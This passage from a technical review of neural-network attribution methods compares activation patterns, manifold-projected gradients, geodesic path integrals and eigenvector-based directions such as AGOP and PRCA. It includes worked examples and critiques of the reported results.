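| Optimal signal preservation | The same, with the correlation matrix | Close to that level |
| Cholesky whitening | Removes what earlier pixels predict | Sometimes better than no transform, but behind the first three |
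| Partial regression | Removes what all other pixels predict | Sometimes better than no transform, but behind the first three |

The first three transforms are closely related, so their similar results are unsurprising. The improvement was also not consistent across all 16 attribution methods.

Sphering and Cholesky whitening produce the same metric and differ only by a rotation, so the gap between their results suggests that the rotation matters in practice. It does not prove this, because Clark and colleagues trained a new model for every transform. The models used the Adam optimiser, and some were convolutional, so they may have learned different functions from differently rotated data. Putting the inverse transform in front of a single trained model would isolate the effect of the coordinates. Clark and colleagues also tried only one order for the Cholesky method, row by row from the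 top left.

They analysed the two-feature example as well as the images, and concluded that only partial regression removes the suppressor's weight. They report a nonzero weight for Cholesky whitening in both orders, but starting with x₂ gives a weight of exactly zero, as in the table above. The best classifier, x₁ − 0.5x₂, is what remains of x₁ after removing the part that x₂ predicts, so it depends on only one of the new features.

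Partial regression still works with more than two features, although they expect it to fail, if the model is linear and the covariance matrix Σ is invertible and known exactly. It replaces x by DΣ⁻¹x, where D is a diagonal matrix that rescales each feature separately. The model's weights on the new features are then D⁻¹Σw, which is the activation pattern with each entry rescaled, so every zero in the pattern stays zero. The poor results on images must have other causes, such as the nonlinear tasks or the difficulty of estimating Σ⁻¹ when neighbouring pixels are almost identical.

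### Patterns for nonlinear models

A nonlinear model has a different gradient at each input, so no single pattern describes it. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend the idea with a method called PatternLocal:

1. Approximate the model near the input by a linear function with weights w. This can be the gradient or the result of a method such as LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input.
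2. Give each training example a weight that is larger the closer it is to the input.
3. Using these weights, compute each feature's covariance with the linear function w · x, and divide by the variance of that function plus a small constant.

Apart from the division, this multiplies w by a local covariance matrix, so the metric varies from point to point. It must also vary when the data lie on a curved surface.

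One test case has three features, x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, where s₁, s₂ and d are independent. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, so x₃ is a suppressor, meaning that it is independent of the label but helps a model remove d from the other features. The function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) recovers s₁s₂ exactly. Where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, its gradient is (1, 2, 1), so x₃ gets half the score of x₂. Multiplying this gradient by the covariance matrix of the whole dataset gives (1, 2, 0).

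Gjølbye and colleagues state that the suppressor's score is zero under any weighting that depends only on distance, but their proof uses the covariance of the whole dataset, so the proof requires a wide neighbourhood. With normally distributed data, all variances equal to 1 and a bell-shaped weighting with standard deviation 1, the pattern is proportional to (0.58, 0.92, 0.17). The suppressor's score is then 18% of the second feature's, not zero. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighted data vary about equally in all directions, so the pattern becomes the gradient again. The width of the neighbourhood is therefore part of the choice of metric.

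On larger images (64 by 64 pixels) with the same kinds of blocks, PatternLocal clearly outperformed the other attribution methods in the two nonlinear tasks. In the hardest setting, where the blocks moved and turned on a correlated background, two simple edge detectors that ignore the model matched or outperformed it. In one task, increasing the share of correlated noise made every other method worse but left PatternLocal stable.

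A second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives the earth mover's distance and the share of the attribution that fell outside the lesions. Lower is better for both. The columns marked "top" include only scores above 0.9, out of a maximum of 1.

| Method | Distance, all | Distance, top | Share outside, all | Share outside, top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 96.9% | 82.7% |
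| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Saliency map | 0.124 | 0.171 | 93.3% | 80.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89.4% | 53.8% |

These figures don't support Gjølbye and colleagues' broad conclusion that PatternLocal consistently outperforms existing methods. With all scores included, PatternLocal was worse than both gradient methods. With only the top scores, it had the smallest distance, but integrated gradients placed less of its attribution outside the lesions. That result varied greatly between images. PatternLocal and LIME scored patches of similar pixels, whereas the gradient methods scored single pixels, so the comparison with LIME is the fairest. PatternLocal was better than LIME on all four measures.

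The researchers tuned each method's settings, including the width of PatternLocal's neighbourhood, by comparing maps with the known answers, which a user with real scans does not have. PatternLocal also needs training data similar to the input, with images aligned so that a given pixel shows the same thing in each. Medical scans are more likely to meet these requirements than everyday photographs.

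### What a pattern explains

The main objection to patterns is that they describe how the data relate to the output, not how sensitive the model is to each feature. In the suppressor example, raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 0.5. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails needs this number, but the pattern's entry for x₂ is zero.

The opposite error is also possible. A model that uses only x₁ has the weights (1, 0), but with the same data its pattern is (2, 0.5). The second feature gets a nonzero score because it is correlated with the first, even though changing it has no effect on the model's output.

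Gjølbye and colleagues reply that their method is faithful to the model because it measures each feature's relation to an approximation of the model's output, not to the true label. Using the label would explain the task instead of the model. This is a fair answer to the objection that patterns ignore the model, but it does not give the engineer the missing number.

Wilming and colleagues offer a better defence. They propose to call a feature important only if it has a statistical relation to the target, because people often assume such a relation when they hear that a feature is important. A map of model weights can mislead people who make this assumption. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates to decide where to remove brain tissue. If a model detects seizures by subtracting noise measured in a healthy region, a large weight on that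 region is a poor reason to operate there.

The surgeon and the engineer need different lists because they are asking different questions. Anyone who reports a pattern should also name the dataset, because the pattern can change while the model stays the same. For example, if the model x₁ − 0.5x₂ is used at a hospital where the two noises are uncorrelated, the rows of Σ become (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the pattern becomes (2, −0.5). The second feature still contains no information about the target, but it now adds noise to the output instead of removing it, and its score is no longer zero.

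## Gradients and paths confined to the data

An activation pattern gives little weight to changes that are rare in the data. Training gives a model no information about how to respond to changes that never occur in the data, but the model's gradient can still point mostly in the directions of those changes. Researchers have tried to remove that part of the gradient and to keep the path of integrated gradients (IG) close to realistic inputs.

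### What the data leave open

Suppose two thermometers in the same tank always agree, so every input has x₂ = x₁. Then all models of the form

f = 2x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)

give the same outputs, whatever the number c, because the last term is always zero. No amount of data from the tank can favour one of them. Their gradients, however, are (2 + c, −c), which is (1, 1) for c = −1, (2, 0) for c = 0 and (101, −99) for c = 99.

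Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and many researchers assume that realistic images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, point out that, if so, training determines a model's behavior only along this surface, while many attribution methods depend mainly on its behavior in directions perpendicular to the surface.

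### The projected gradient

The tangent space at an input is the set of directions in which a very small step stays on the surface. If it has k dimensions, we can choose k perpendicular directions of length one within it and make them the columns of a matrix B. The projected gradient is

P∇f, with P = BBᵀ

The projection P keeps the part of the gradient that lies along the surface and removes the rest. For the thermometers, B is the single column (1, 1)/√2, every entry of P is ½, and the projected gradient is (1, 1) for every c. Any two models that agree on the surface have the same projected gradient there, because they have the same derivative in every tangent direction.

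A rotation of the features turns B into QB and P into QPQᵀ. The new projected gradient is

QPQᵀQ∇f = Q(P∇f)

so it is the same arrow in every orthonormal basis. Its components still depend on the axes. After a 45-degree turn, (1, 1) becomes (1.41, 0).

The projection also requires a metric to define which directions are perpendicular to the surface. If we record the second temperature in a unit half as large, the data lie along (1, 2) and the projected gradient becomes (0.4, 0.8), whereas converting the old projected gradient to the new units would give (1, 2).

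### DNA letters

For DNA, the surface is known exactly. Networks usually read each position as four numbers, one each for the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. This is called one-hot encoding. The four numbers always add up to one, which confines them to a flat three-dimensional region called a simplex. The direction perpendicular to it is n = (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, so for a position with derivatives g, the projection is

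g − (g · n)n = g − (μ, μ, μ, μ)

where μ is the mean of the four derivatives. Derivatives of (5, 3, 3, 1) become (2, 0, 0, −2), while (3, 3, 3, 3) becomes zero. A saliency map would show the second position as important, although a linear model with these derivatives gives the same output for all four letters. The estimated effect of replacing one letter with another is the difference between their derivatives, which the correction leaves alone.

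If the four letters are equally common, their covariance matrix is P/4. The corrected gradient is then four times the activation pattern, so the two remedies differ only in scale.

Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, proposed this correction and tested it on artificial DNA. They generated 20,000 sequences of 200 letters and planted motifs in them, which are short patterns that certain proteins bind to. The networks had to recognise sequences with motifs from a set of five proteins. They trained four kinds of convolutional network 50 times each and compared the maps with the planted motifs using three similarity measures. The correction consistently improved saliency maps, IG, SmoothGrad and expected gradients.

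Nobody knows the correct map for real protein-binding data, so the researchers used the average map of 50 networks as a substitute. The correction improved the maps at positions where the gradient pointed far off the simplex, which suggests that the part it removes varies randomly between networks. The corrected maps of individual sequences are weaker evidence, because for several of the models the researchers picked examples with large angles and clear motifs.

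They also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex at each position. It exceeded 30 degrees at about 20–40% of positions, 45 degrees at 10–20% and 60 degrees at 5–15%. Random directions in four dimensions would exceed these angles 39%, 18% and 6% of the time, so the gradients were hardly closer to the simplex than chance, although the researchers say that the learned functions largely align with it.

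Even after the correction, the gradient depends partly on how the network behaves away from real DNA. Real DNA occupies only the corners of the simplex, and a network can behave in any way between them. For example, the functions x_A and x_A², where x_A is the number for letter A, agree on all real DNA. But where the letter is A, their derivatives are 1 and 2 before the correction, and 0.75 and 1.5 after it. Replacing each letter in turn and running the network again is safer because it uses only real sequences. Majdandzic and colleagues note that this method does not need the correction.

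How subtracting the mean affects IG depends on the baseline. With the all-zero baseline used in the study, the path leaves the simplex, and the subtraction changes the total of the scores. With a baseline of ¼ for every letter, the subtraction changes only how each position's total is divided among the four letters.

### Surfaces learned from images

The surface of realistic photographs has no known equation, so researchers estimate it with an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The decoder's derivatives with respect to the code give the directions tangent to the estimated surface.

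In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used autoencoders to test whether attributions make more sense to people when they lie closer to the tangent space of the data. For each attribution E, they computed ‖PE‖/‖E‖, the length of its projection onto the tangent space as a fraction of its total length. For a random vector in d dimensions and a k-dimensional tangent space, this fraction is about √(k/d), which is 0.1 for their handwritten digits (k = 10, d = 1,024). On all six datasets, the fraction for plain gradients was higher than for a random vector but lower than for integrated gradients, gradient times input and SmoothGrad.

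The fraction is the same in every orthonormal basis for gradients and SmoothGrad. For the other two methods it can change with the basis, because their scores do not transform like the coordinates of a vector. In the earlier example, the IG scores were (6, 4). If these were a vector's coordinates, rotating the axes by 45 degrees would change them to (7.07, −1.41), but IG gives (10.5, −0.5).

In a user study, participants judged the part of an attribution in the tangent space to be more structured than the perpendicular part. This result provides little information about the model, because the tangent part consists of changes the decoder can make to an image. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that the tangent part always looks structured, even for a random attribution.

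They also found that accurate networks do not always have gradients close to the tangent space. During standard training, the alignment got worse as the networks fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training with alterations of limited Euclidean length improved it on every dataset. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, proved a result that helps explain this. Small random noise u changes the output by about u · ∇f. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖², and the noise perpendicular to the surface contributes σ²‖∇f − P∇f‖² of it. The gradient therefore lies close to the tangent space exactly when the model responds little to noise perpendicular to the surface.

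### Shortest paths on a learned surface

With a black baseline, IG's straight line passes through dimmed copies of the photograph, which may be unlike anything in the data. Other path methods follow a different curve γ between the same two points, with the scores

scoreᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt

where γᵢ′ is the rate at which feature i changes along the curve. Completeness holds for every such path.

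*Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) takes the metric from the decoder of a variational autoencoder. If J is the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, the metric on latent codes is G = JᵀJ, which measures a small step in the code by how much it changes the image. The shortest path under this metric, called a geodesic, changes the pixels as little as possible while passing only through images that the decoder can produce.

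The method starts with evenly spaced points on a straight line between two latent codes. It then runs gradient descent for at most 300 rounds, moving the points to reduce the sum of squared differences between successive decoded images. Finally, it integrates the classifier's pixel gradients along the decoded path.

The method was tested on photographs of pets and flowers. Lower scores are better for both infidelity, which measures how badly an attribution predicts the effect of changing the input, and sensitivity, which measures how much the attribution changes when the input changes slightly.

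| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Infidelity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 | 7.65 | 0.74 | 15.26 |
| IG averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 4.30 | 0.38 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 1.86 | 0.21 | 3.46 |

The maps also changed less when the researchers altered images specifically to make IG maps misleading, though they acknowledge that new attacks could target their own method.

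The classifiers in these tests were trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions, not the original photographs, so the results do not show how well the method explains a classifier trained in the usual way. The researchers also had to add plain black and white images to the autoencoder's training data so that it could reproduce the baselines, and the learned surface reaches the black baseline only because of this addition.

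### Choosing a path and splitting the integral

A geodesic defined by distances between images passes through the same images in every orthonormal basis. But the method splits the integral along this path among features, and that split depends on the basis.

Suppose the data lie on the unit circle. The model is x₁x₂, the baseline is (1, 0) and the input is (0.6, 0.8). The shortest path on the data is an arc of the circle. The table compares this arc with the straight line, in the original axes and after a 45-degree rotation.

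| Path | Scores for x₁ and x₂ | Scores in the turned axes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | (−0.16, 0.64) | (0.24, 0.24) | 0.48 |
| Arc | (−0.22, 0.70) | (0.24, 0.24) | 0.48 |

In the original axes, using a path that follows the data changes the scores slightly. In the rotated axes, the model is a difference of two squares, each depending on only one coordinate. Each coordinate's score therefore depends only on where that coordinate starts and ends, not on the path between. Switching axes changes the scores much more than switching paths does.

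For a linear model, each feature's score in any basis is its derivative times its total change, so the choice of path does not affect the score.

The change in output over any stretch of the path does not depend on the axes. A coordinate-free explanation could therefore describe stages of the path instead of pixels, by reporting how much the output rises during each stage from baseline to input and showing the images along the way.

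### A metric from the model's own gradient

*Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (Salek and Enguehard, 2025) derives its metric, G = ∇f∇fᵀ, from the model f being explained. A small step u has length |u · ∇f|, the size of the resulting change in output. The length of a path is the total amount by which the output rises and falls along it.

The shortest path under this metric is not unique. Any path on which the output only rises, or only falls, has the minimum length, |f(x) − f(x′)|. For 3x₁ + 4x₂ between (0, 0) and (2, 1), the straight line has length 10, and so does a path that raises one feature at a time. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that geodesics are not unique where the gradient is zero, but they are also not unique wherever the path can move without changing the output.

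They also propose an axiom called No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires the absolute scores to add up to the absolute change in output. They state as a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a geodesic. The linear model x₁ − x₂ is a counterexample. Between (0, 0) and (2, 1), every path gives the scores 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, but the output changes by only 1. If we rotate the axes so that one points along (2, 1), every path gives the scores 1 and 0, and the axiom holds.

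Salek and Enguehard approximate the geodesics in two ways. For data with few dimensions, they connect each sampled point to its nearest neighbours and search this network for the path with the lowest total weight. The weight of a link is its length times the average gradient magnitude along it. Unlike the original metric, this weighting also counts steps that leave the output unchanged, so it usually does select a path. For images, they start from the straight line and adjust it to avoid large gradients without straying too far.

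They deleted the highest-scoring pixels from 100 photographs and measured the drop in the predicted probability. The average drop across different amounts of deletion was 0.27 for their method, 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for random scores. They give no confidence intervals. Their method took about 14 minutes to explain each image, compared with one second for IG.

### Paths through predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) begins with a path through the model's predictions, from the class probabilities for the image to equal probabilities for all classes. Equal probabilities represent the absence of information, so no baseline image is necessary.

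Distances between predictions are measured with the Fisher–Rao metric, a standard choice in statistics. The square roots of a prediction's probabilities form a vector of length one, so each prediction is a point on a sphere. The geodesic between two predictions is the arc between their points, with the coordinates squared to turn them back into probabilities. For two classes, the halfway point between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.724, 0.276), whereas the ordinary average is (0.7, 0.3).

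The method then looks for images whose predictions follow this path. At each step, it uses the metric

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where p is the list of probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal, and J contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the pixels. This metric measures how much a change to the image alters the prediction. Many changes have length zero, since there are far more pixels than classes. The researchers therefore add a penalty on the ordinary length of each step, a limit on that length, and two terms that favour smooth images and smooth steps.

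The length penalty, the limit and the smoothing terms make the path depend on how the input is represented. The penalty and the limit are the same in every orthonormal basis, but stretching an axis would change them. The smoothing terms compare neighbouring pixels, so getting the same path in other axes would require converting these terms along with the image.

The tests covered 1,001 ImageNet photographs and six networks, and compared the method with ten existing ones. Some of the results for a ResNet-18 appear below. Magnitude-aligned scoring (MAS) is a version of the insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the scores match the model's growing confidence.

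| Method | MAS insertion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRInGe | 0.597 | 0.492 | 0.130 |
| FRInGe without smoothing | 0.399 | 0.347 | 0.207 |
| Same target predictions, ordinary gradient steps | 0.414 | 0.358 | 0.195 |
| IG | 0.443 | 0.415 | 0.178 |
| Blur IG | 0.577 | 0.563 | 0.096 |
| Geodesic IG (Salek and Enguehard) | 0.453 | 0.430 | 0.135 |
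| Manifold IG | 0.440 | 0.405 | 0.197 |

FRInGe had a better MAS insertion score than any of the existing methods on five of the six networks. Blur IG, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image, had the best ordinary insertion and deletion scores. The tests replaced pixels with blurred ones, which may have helped Blur IG.

The Fisher–Rao metric does not seem to be the main reason for FRInGe's success. Without smoothing, steps using the metric did slightly worse than ordinary gradient steps on all six networks, and both did worse than IG on the ResNet-18. Smoothing produced most of the gain, but the researchers did not test ordinary steps with both smoothing terms on the whole dataset, so the metric may help when combined with those terms.

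Geodesic IG beat IG in insertion and deletion on every network, which supports the claim that avoiding large gradients improves the ranking of pixels. But its infidelity was in the thousands, compared with less than 1 for IG, so the sizes of its scores poorly predicted the effect of small changes to the input. Manifold IG did no better than IG overall, but the version tested was simplified, with a ready-made autoencoder and only 12 points on each path.

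FRInGe took 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps. It also does not always reach an image with equal probabilities, and its scores add up to the change in output from the image it reaches.

### Errors in the surface

A small error in the estimated surface can reverse the signs of a projected gradient. For the thermometer model with c = 99, the gradient is (101, −99) and the correct projection is (1, 1). If the estimated tangent direction is off by one degree, the projection can become (−0.73, −0.76). The error is largest when the gradient points mostly away from the data, which is also when projection is most needed.

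The projection also depends on the number of latent dimensions. The surface leaves out realistic changes if there are too few, but with as many as there are pixels, the tangent space contains every direction and the projection removes nothing. Bordt and colleagues could not simply use the best image generators, because these need very large latent spaces.

Like an activation pattern, a projected gradient can hide the effect of a faulty sensor, even if the surface is perfect. If the second thermometer reads one degree too high, the output stays the same for c = 0 but falls by 99 for c = 99, although both models have the projected gradient (1, 1). Salek and Enguehard make the related point that keeping paths close to the data may smooth over model-specific biases.

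## Directions computed from the model

Salek and Enguehard built their path metric from ∇f∇fᵀ, which depends only on the model's gradient at one input. Averaging this matrix over a dataset gives a way to compute axes from the model instead of choosing them in advance. Several groups have proposed such axes for the input and for hidden layers.

### Averaging products of derivatives

Let K be the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the inputs x in a dataset. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the derivatives for features i and j. The diagonal therefore holds each feature's average squared saliency, which depends on the axes. For any direction u of length one,

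uᵀKu

is the average squared derivative along u.

The off-diagonal entries of K contain the information that the averaged squares leave out. The gradients (2, 1) and (0, 1) from the SmoothGrad example have the same averaged squares as (2, −1) and (0, 1), but the rows of K are (2, 1) and (1, 1) for the first pair, and (2, −1) and (−1, 1) for the second. Anyone who saves the whole matrix can calculate the averaged squares in any basis.

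Rotating the features turns K into QKQᵀ. The eigenvalues stay the same, and each eigenvector v becomes Qv, which is the same direction in the new coordinates. For the first pair of gradients, the eigenvalues are 2.62 and 0.38, and the eigenvector for the larger one is (0.85, 0.53). If we use the eigenvectors as axes, K is diagonal and the averaged squares equal the eigenvalues. By the Schur–Horn theorem, the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues have the largest possible total of averaged squares for any k perpendicular directions.

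### Principal sensitivity maps

Koyamada and colleagues proposed these eigenvectors in 2014 under the name Principal Sensitivity Analysis. Their first map is the v that maximises vᵀKv subject to vᵀv = 1. This is principal component analysis (PCA) applied to gradients instead of data, without subtracting the mean. Unlike averaged squares, the entries of v have signs. The overall sign is arbitrary because −v is an equally good solution, but two pixels with opposite signs have opposite effects.

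They tried the method on artificial digits of 28 by 28 pixels. Each image was one of ten templates, with a fifth of its pixels flipped on average and some noise added. They trained a network to recognise these digits, with an error rate of 0.36%, and computed K for the logarithm of each digit's predicted probability. In the first map for a digit, strokes whose presence indicates the digit had the opposite sign from strokes whose absence indicates it, a difference that the averaged squares did not show.

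Another eigenvector was sometimes more useful than the first. When the data contained only 4s and 9s, the network's output for 9 was more sensitive to the third map than to the first. The third map is strongest along the top stroke, and that stroke is enough to tell the two digits apart.

Koyamada and colleagues observed that about 10 of the 784 directions dominated the network's sensitivity when it distinguished pairs of digits. This is unsurprising for the artificial digits, because ten templates differ from one another along at most nine directions. The maps for real handwritten digits were less readable and mainly showed that the margins don't matter. The researchers attributed this to variation in the digits' position and slant, which makes a given pixel represent different parts of a digit in different images.

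They also tried a sparse version, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of each map's entries and highlighted the essential pixels more clearly. But this penalty depends on the pixel axes, so if the features were rotated, the sparse maps would not rotate with them as the eigenvectors would.

### Models that depend on few directions

The case for eigenvectors is strongest when the model's output depends on only a few input directions. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, consider functions of the form f(x) = g(Ax), where A has only r rows. Such a function varies within an r-dimensional space, sometimes called its active subspace, and is constant in every perpendicular direction. All its gradients lie in this space, so K has at most r nonzero eigenvalues.

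The model (x₁ + x₂)³, for example, has r = 1. For any dataset with at least one nonzero gradient, the only eigenvector with a nonzero eigenvalue is (1, 1)/√2. Moving an input in the perpendicular direction does not change the output, whichever coordinates describe the input.

With r = 2 or more, the space still belongs to the function, but the axes within it can be a poor description. Tansley and colleagues give the example

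f = max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0)

with data spread equally over the four combinations of signs. The gradients are (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so the rows of K are (½, ¼) and (¼, ½). Its eigenvectors are the diagonals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ¾ and ¼. Yet the function is a sum of two parts, each depending on a single feature. The original axes separate these parts and the eigenvectors mix them, because the eigenvectors rank directions by sensitivity and take no account of how the function splits up.

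### The average gradient outer product

Researchers who study how networks learn call K the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces it to statistics papers from 1989 and 2001. It attracted new interest after Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a link between K and a network's weights. If W is the first layer's weight matrix, their hypothesis, the neural feature ansatz, is that training makes WᵀW proportional to K. (Later versions allow a power of K.)

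If the hypothesis is correct, the eigenvectors of K are also the directions that the first layer amplifies most, which would be a reason to regard them as the network's own axes. Whether the hypothesis holds doesn't depend on the choice of orthonormal basis, because a rotation Q turns WᵀW into QWᵀWQᵀ and K into QKQᵀ. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.97 between K and WᵀW for four tasks with photographs of faces. Across 121 tasks with tabular data and all layers of the networks, the median correlation was above 0.85.

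However, the link does not always hold. Tansley and colleagues proved a version for networks with L linear layers, in which WᵀW equals K to the power 1/L under certain training conditions. Their two-feature example is a counterexample for nonlinear networks. A network with two hidden neurons can compute it exactly with W equal to the identity matrix, which amplifies all directions equally, even though K has unequal eigenvalues. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) derives an alternative formula from the conditions that hold when training has converged. This formula agrees better with the learned weights and explains why the original hypothesis works in most settings.

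Many applications use only the diagonal of K, which makes the result depend on the stored axes again. Radhakrishnan and colleagues displayed the diagonal as an image for a network that detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, and the bright pixels were around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.22%. The pixel axes were useful here because the faces were roughly aligned, so a pixel near an eye in one photograph was near an eye in the others.

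*AGOP as Explanation* tested the diagonal of K with and without alignment, using the small images of T-shaped and L-shaped blocks from the whitening experiments and measuring the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the block. In one nonlinear task with blocks in fixed positions, the diagonal scored 0.337, compared with 0.048 for integrated gradients (IG) and 0.060 for random maps. When the blocks moved and turned, the diagonal scored only 0.080, while IG scored 0.540.

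### Whole matrix or diagonal

For tabular data, there is a case for keeping the original columns as the coordinate basis. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *xRFM*, repeatedly fit a model, compute its K and use K to reweight the inputs for the next fit. An earlier version of their method measured the similarity of inputs by Euclidean distance, so it treated all rotations of the data alike. They saw this as a disadvantage because each column of a table can have its own meaning. The new version uses either all of K or only its diagonal, whichever predicts held-out data better.

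On 100 regression datasets, xRFM was more accurate than 31 other methods. It also splits large datasets into parts and uses other distance measures, so this result doesn't show how much the choice between K and its diagonal contributed.

The diagonal of K and its first eigenvector can rank different features highest. In a breast cancer dataset, the largest diagonal entry was for the mean number of concave points in the outlines of cell nuclei, while the largest entry in the first eigenvector was for the variability of the nuclei's compactness. Both results are correct, because the diagonal combines all the eigenvectors, each weighted by its eigenvalue, not just the first.

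*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses the eigenvectors of K to filter the gradient, then scores the original input features. It drops eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 1% of the largest, multiplies an input's gradient by what remains of K, and multiplies each entry of the result by that feature's difference from its average. The filtered gradient rotates with the axes, but the entry-by-entry product does not, so a rotation changes the final scores just as it changes those of gradient times input.

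In an artificial linear task where only 5 of 20 features mattered, the method gave the irrelevant features 6.6% of the attribution, compared with 24.5% for IG. In a task with interactions, it gave them 40.2%, compared with 52.6% for IG. These tasks suit the filter because the irrelevant directions are whole input features and the true function has no gradient along them. On two real datasets, Katakam removed the highest-ranked features and retrained the model. All five methods performed about equally well, with the new method last on one dataset and third on the other.

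*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) uses eigenvectors of K as "concept vectors", but computes them from a separately trained kernel model instead of the model under study. They are the directions to which the kernel model is sensitive, and further tests are needed to show whether the model under study uses them.

### Principal relevant components

K measures what would happen if an input moved in some direction, even if inputs hardly ever do. Chormai and colleagues instead look for directions that contribute to the output the model actually gave. They start from the score of a direction u for gradient times input or IG, which is (u · d)(u · a). Here d is the list of activations in a hidden layer, with a zero baseline, and a describes how the output responds to them. Averaged over many inputs, this score equals

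uᵀM̄u, where M̄ is the average of (adᵀ + daᵀ)/2

The eigenvectors of M̄ with the largest eigenvalues have the highest average scores. Chormai and colleagues call the method of finding these eigenvectors principal relevant component analysis (PRCA). If a equals d for every input, PRCA reduces to PCA without mean subtraction.

PRCA and PCA can give different directions. Suppose a layer has two neurons, its activations are (3, 1) or (−3, 1) equally often, and the output is the second activation. PCA without mean subtraction gives the direction of the first neuron, where the activations are largest. PRCA gives the direction of the second, because the rows of M̄ are (0, 0) and (0, 1).

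When a is a gradient, rotating the layer's axes rotates the directions with them. The experiments, however, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Shapley values. With these methods, each entry of a is a neuron's score divided by its activation, so a depends on the neuron axes before any eigenvectors are computed. In layers that follow a ReLU, there is at least some reason to treat those axes as privileged.

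To test the method, Chormai and colleagues computed one direction per class from 10,000 lists of activations, taken at 20 random locations in each of 500 training images from that class. For new images, they kept only the part of the relevance that passed through this direction and traced it back to the pixels. They then removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, starting with the most relevant, filled the gaps from the surroundings, and recorded how quickly the output fell. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for four of their six settings, where lower is better.

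| Direction kept | VGG16, LRP | NFNet, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | ResNet18, LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 8.82 | 4.81 |
| Most relevant single channel | 7.67 | 4.55 | 7.30 | 3.98 |
| First principal component | 7.92 | 6.64 | 6.07 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 | 5.75 | 3.80 |
| All directions | 5.97 | 3.75 | 5.30 | 3.60 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.30 | ±0.10 | ±0.29 | ±0.42 |

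Every row of the table is based on removing the same kind of patch, so the comparison is fairer than tests that delete wavelets for one method and pixels for another. The first two columns are strong evidence that a direction computed from the model can beat both a stored axis and a principal component. With Shapley values, the lead over the principal component is about as large as the error bar, and on ResNet18 it is much smaller. With LRP on VGG16, one direction even did better than the whole layer, which did not happen in any other column. The researchers suggest that projecting onto this direction removes negative contributions that hide mildly relevant parts of the image.

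Because a single direction can combine several reasons for a decision, Chormai and colleagues divide the layer into subspaces, chosen so that each is highly relevant for some images and none dominates. For the class "basketball", four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. When patches were removed according to all four maps at once, VGG16 with LRP scored 2.81, compared with 4.07 for random subspaces. The search for subspaces has no exact solution, so it starts from a random rotation and improves it step by step, and different starting points may lead to different subspaces.

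### Why rescaling changes the eigenvectors

The eigenvectors of K represent the same directions after the features are rotated, but generally not after their units are changed. Under a general linear change of features z = Ax, K becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀKA⁻¹. The condition vᵀv = 1, which sets length by the Euclidean metric, keeps the same form in the new coordinates and so picks out a different set of vectors.

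For the earlier function max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0), the first eigenvector of K is (1, 1)/√2. Recording the second feature in a unit half as large halves the derivatives with respect to it, so the rows of K become (0.5, 0.125) and (0.125, 0.125). The first eigenvector is then proportional to (1, 0.30), which is (1, 0.15) in the old units. The change of unit has moved the most sensitive direction from halfway between the two feature axes to nearly along the first.

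Bushnaq and colleagues remove this dependence by combining K with a matrix from the data. Their interaction basis describes the activations in a hidden layer, and K sums over all the network's outputs. The construction has four steps:

1. Average the products of the activations to get a matrix G.
2. Change the coordinates so that G becomes the identity matrix, leaving out any direction in which the activations are always zero.
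3. Compute K in these whitened coordinates and rotate the axes onto its eigenvectors.
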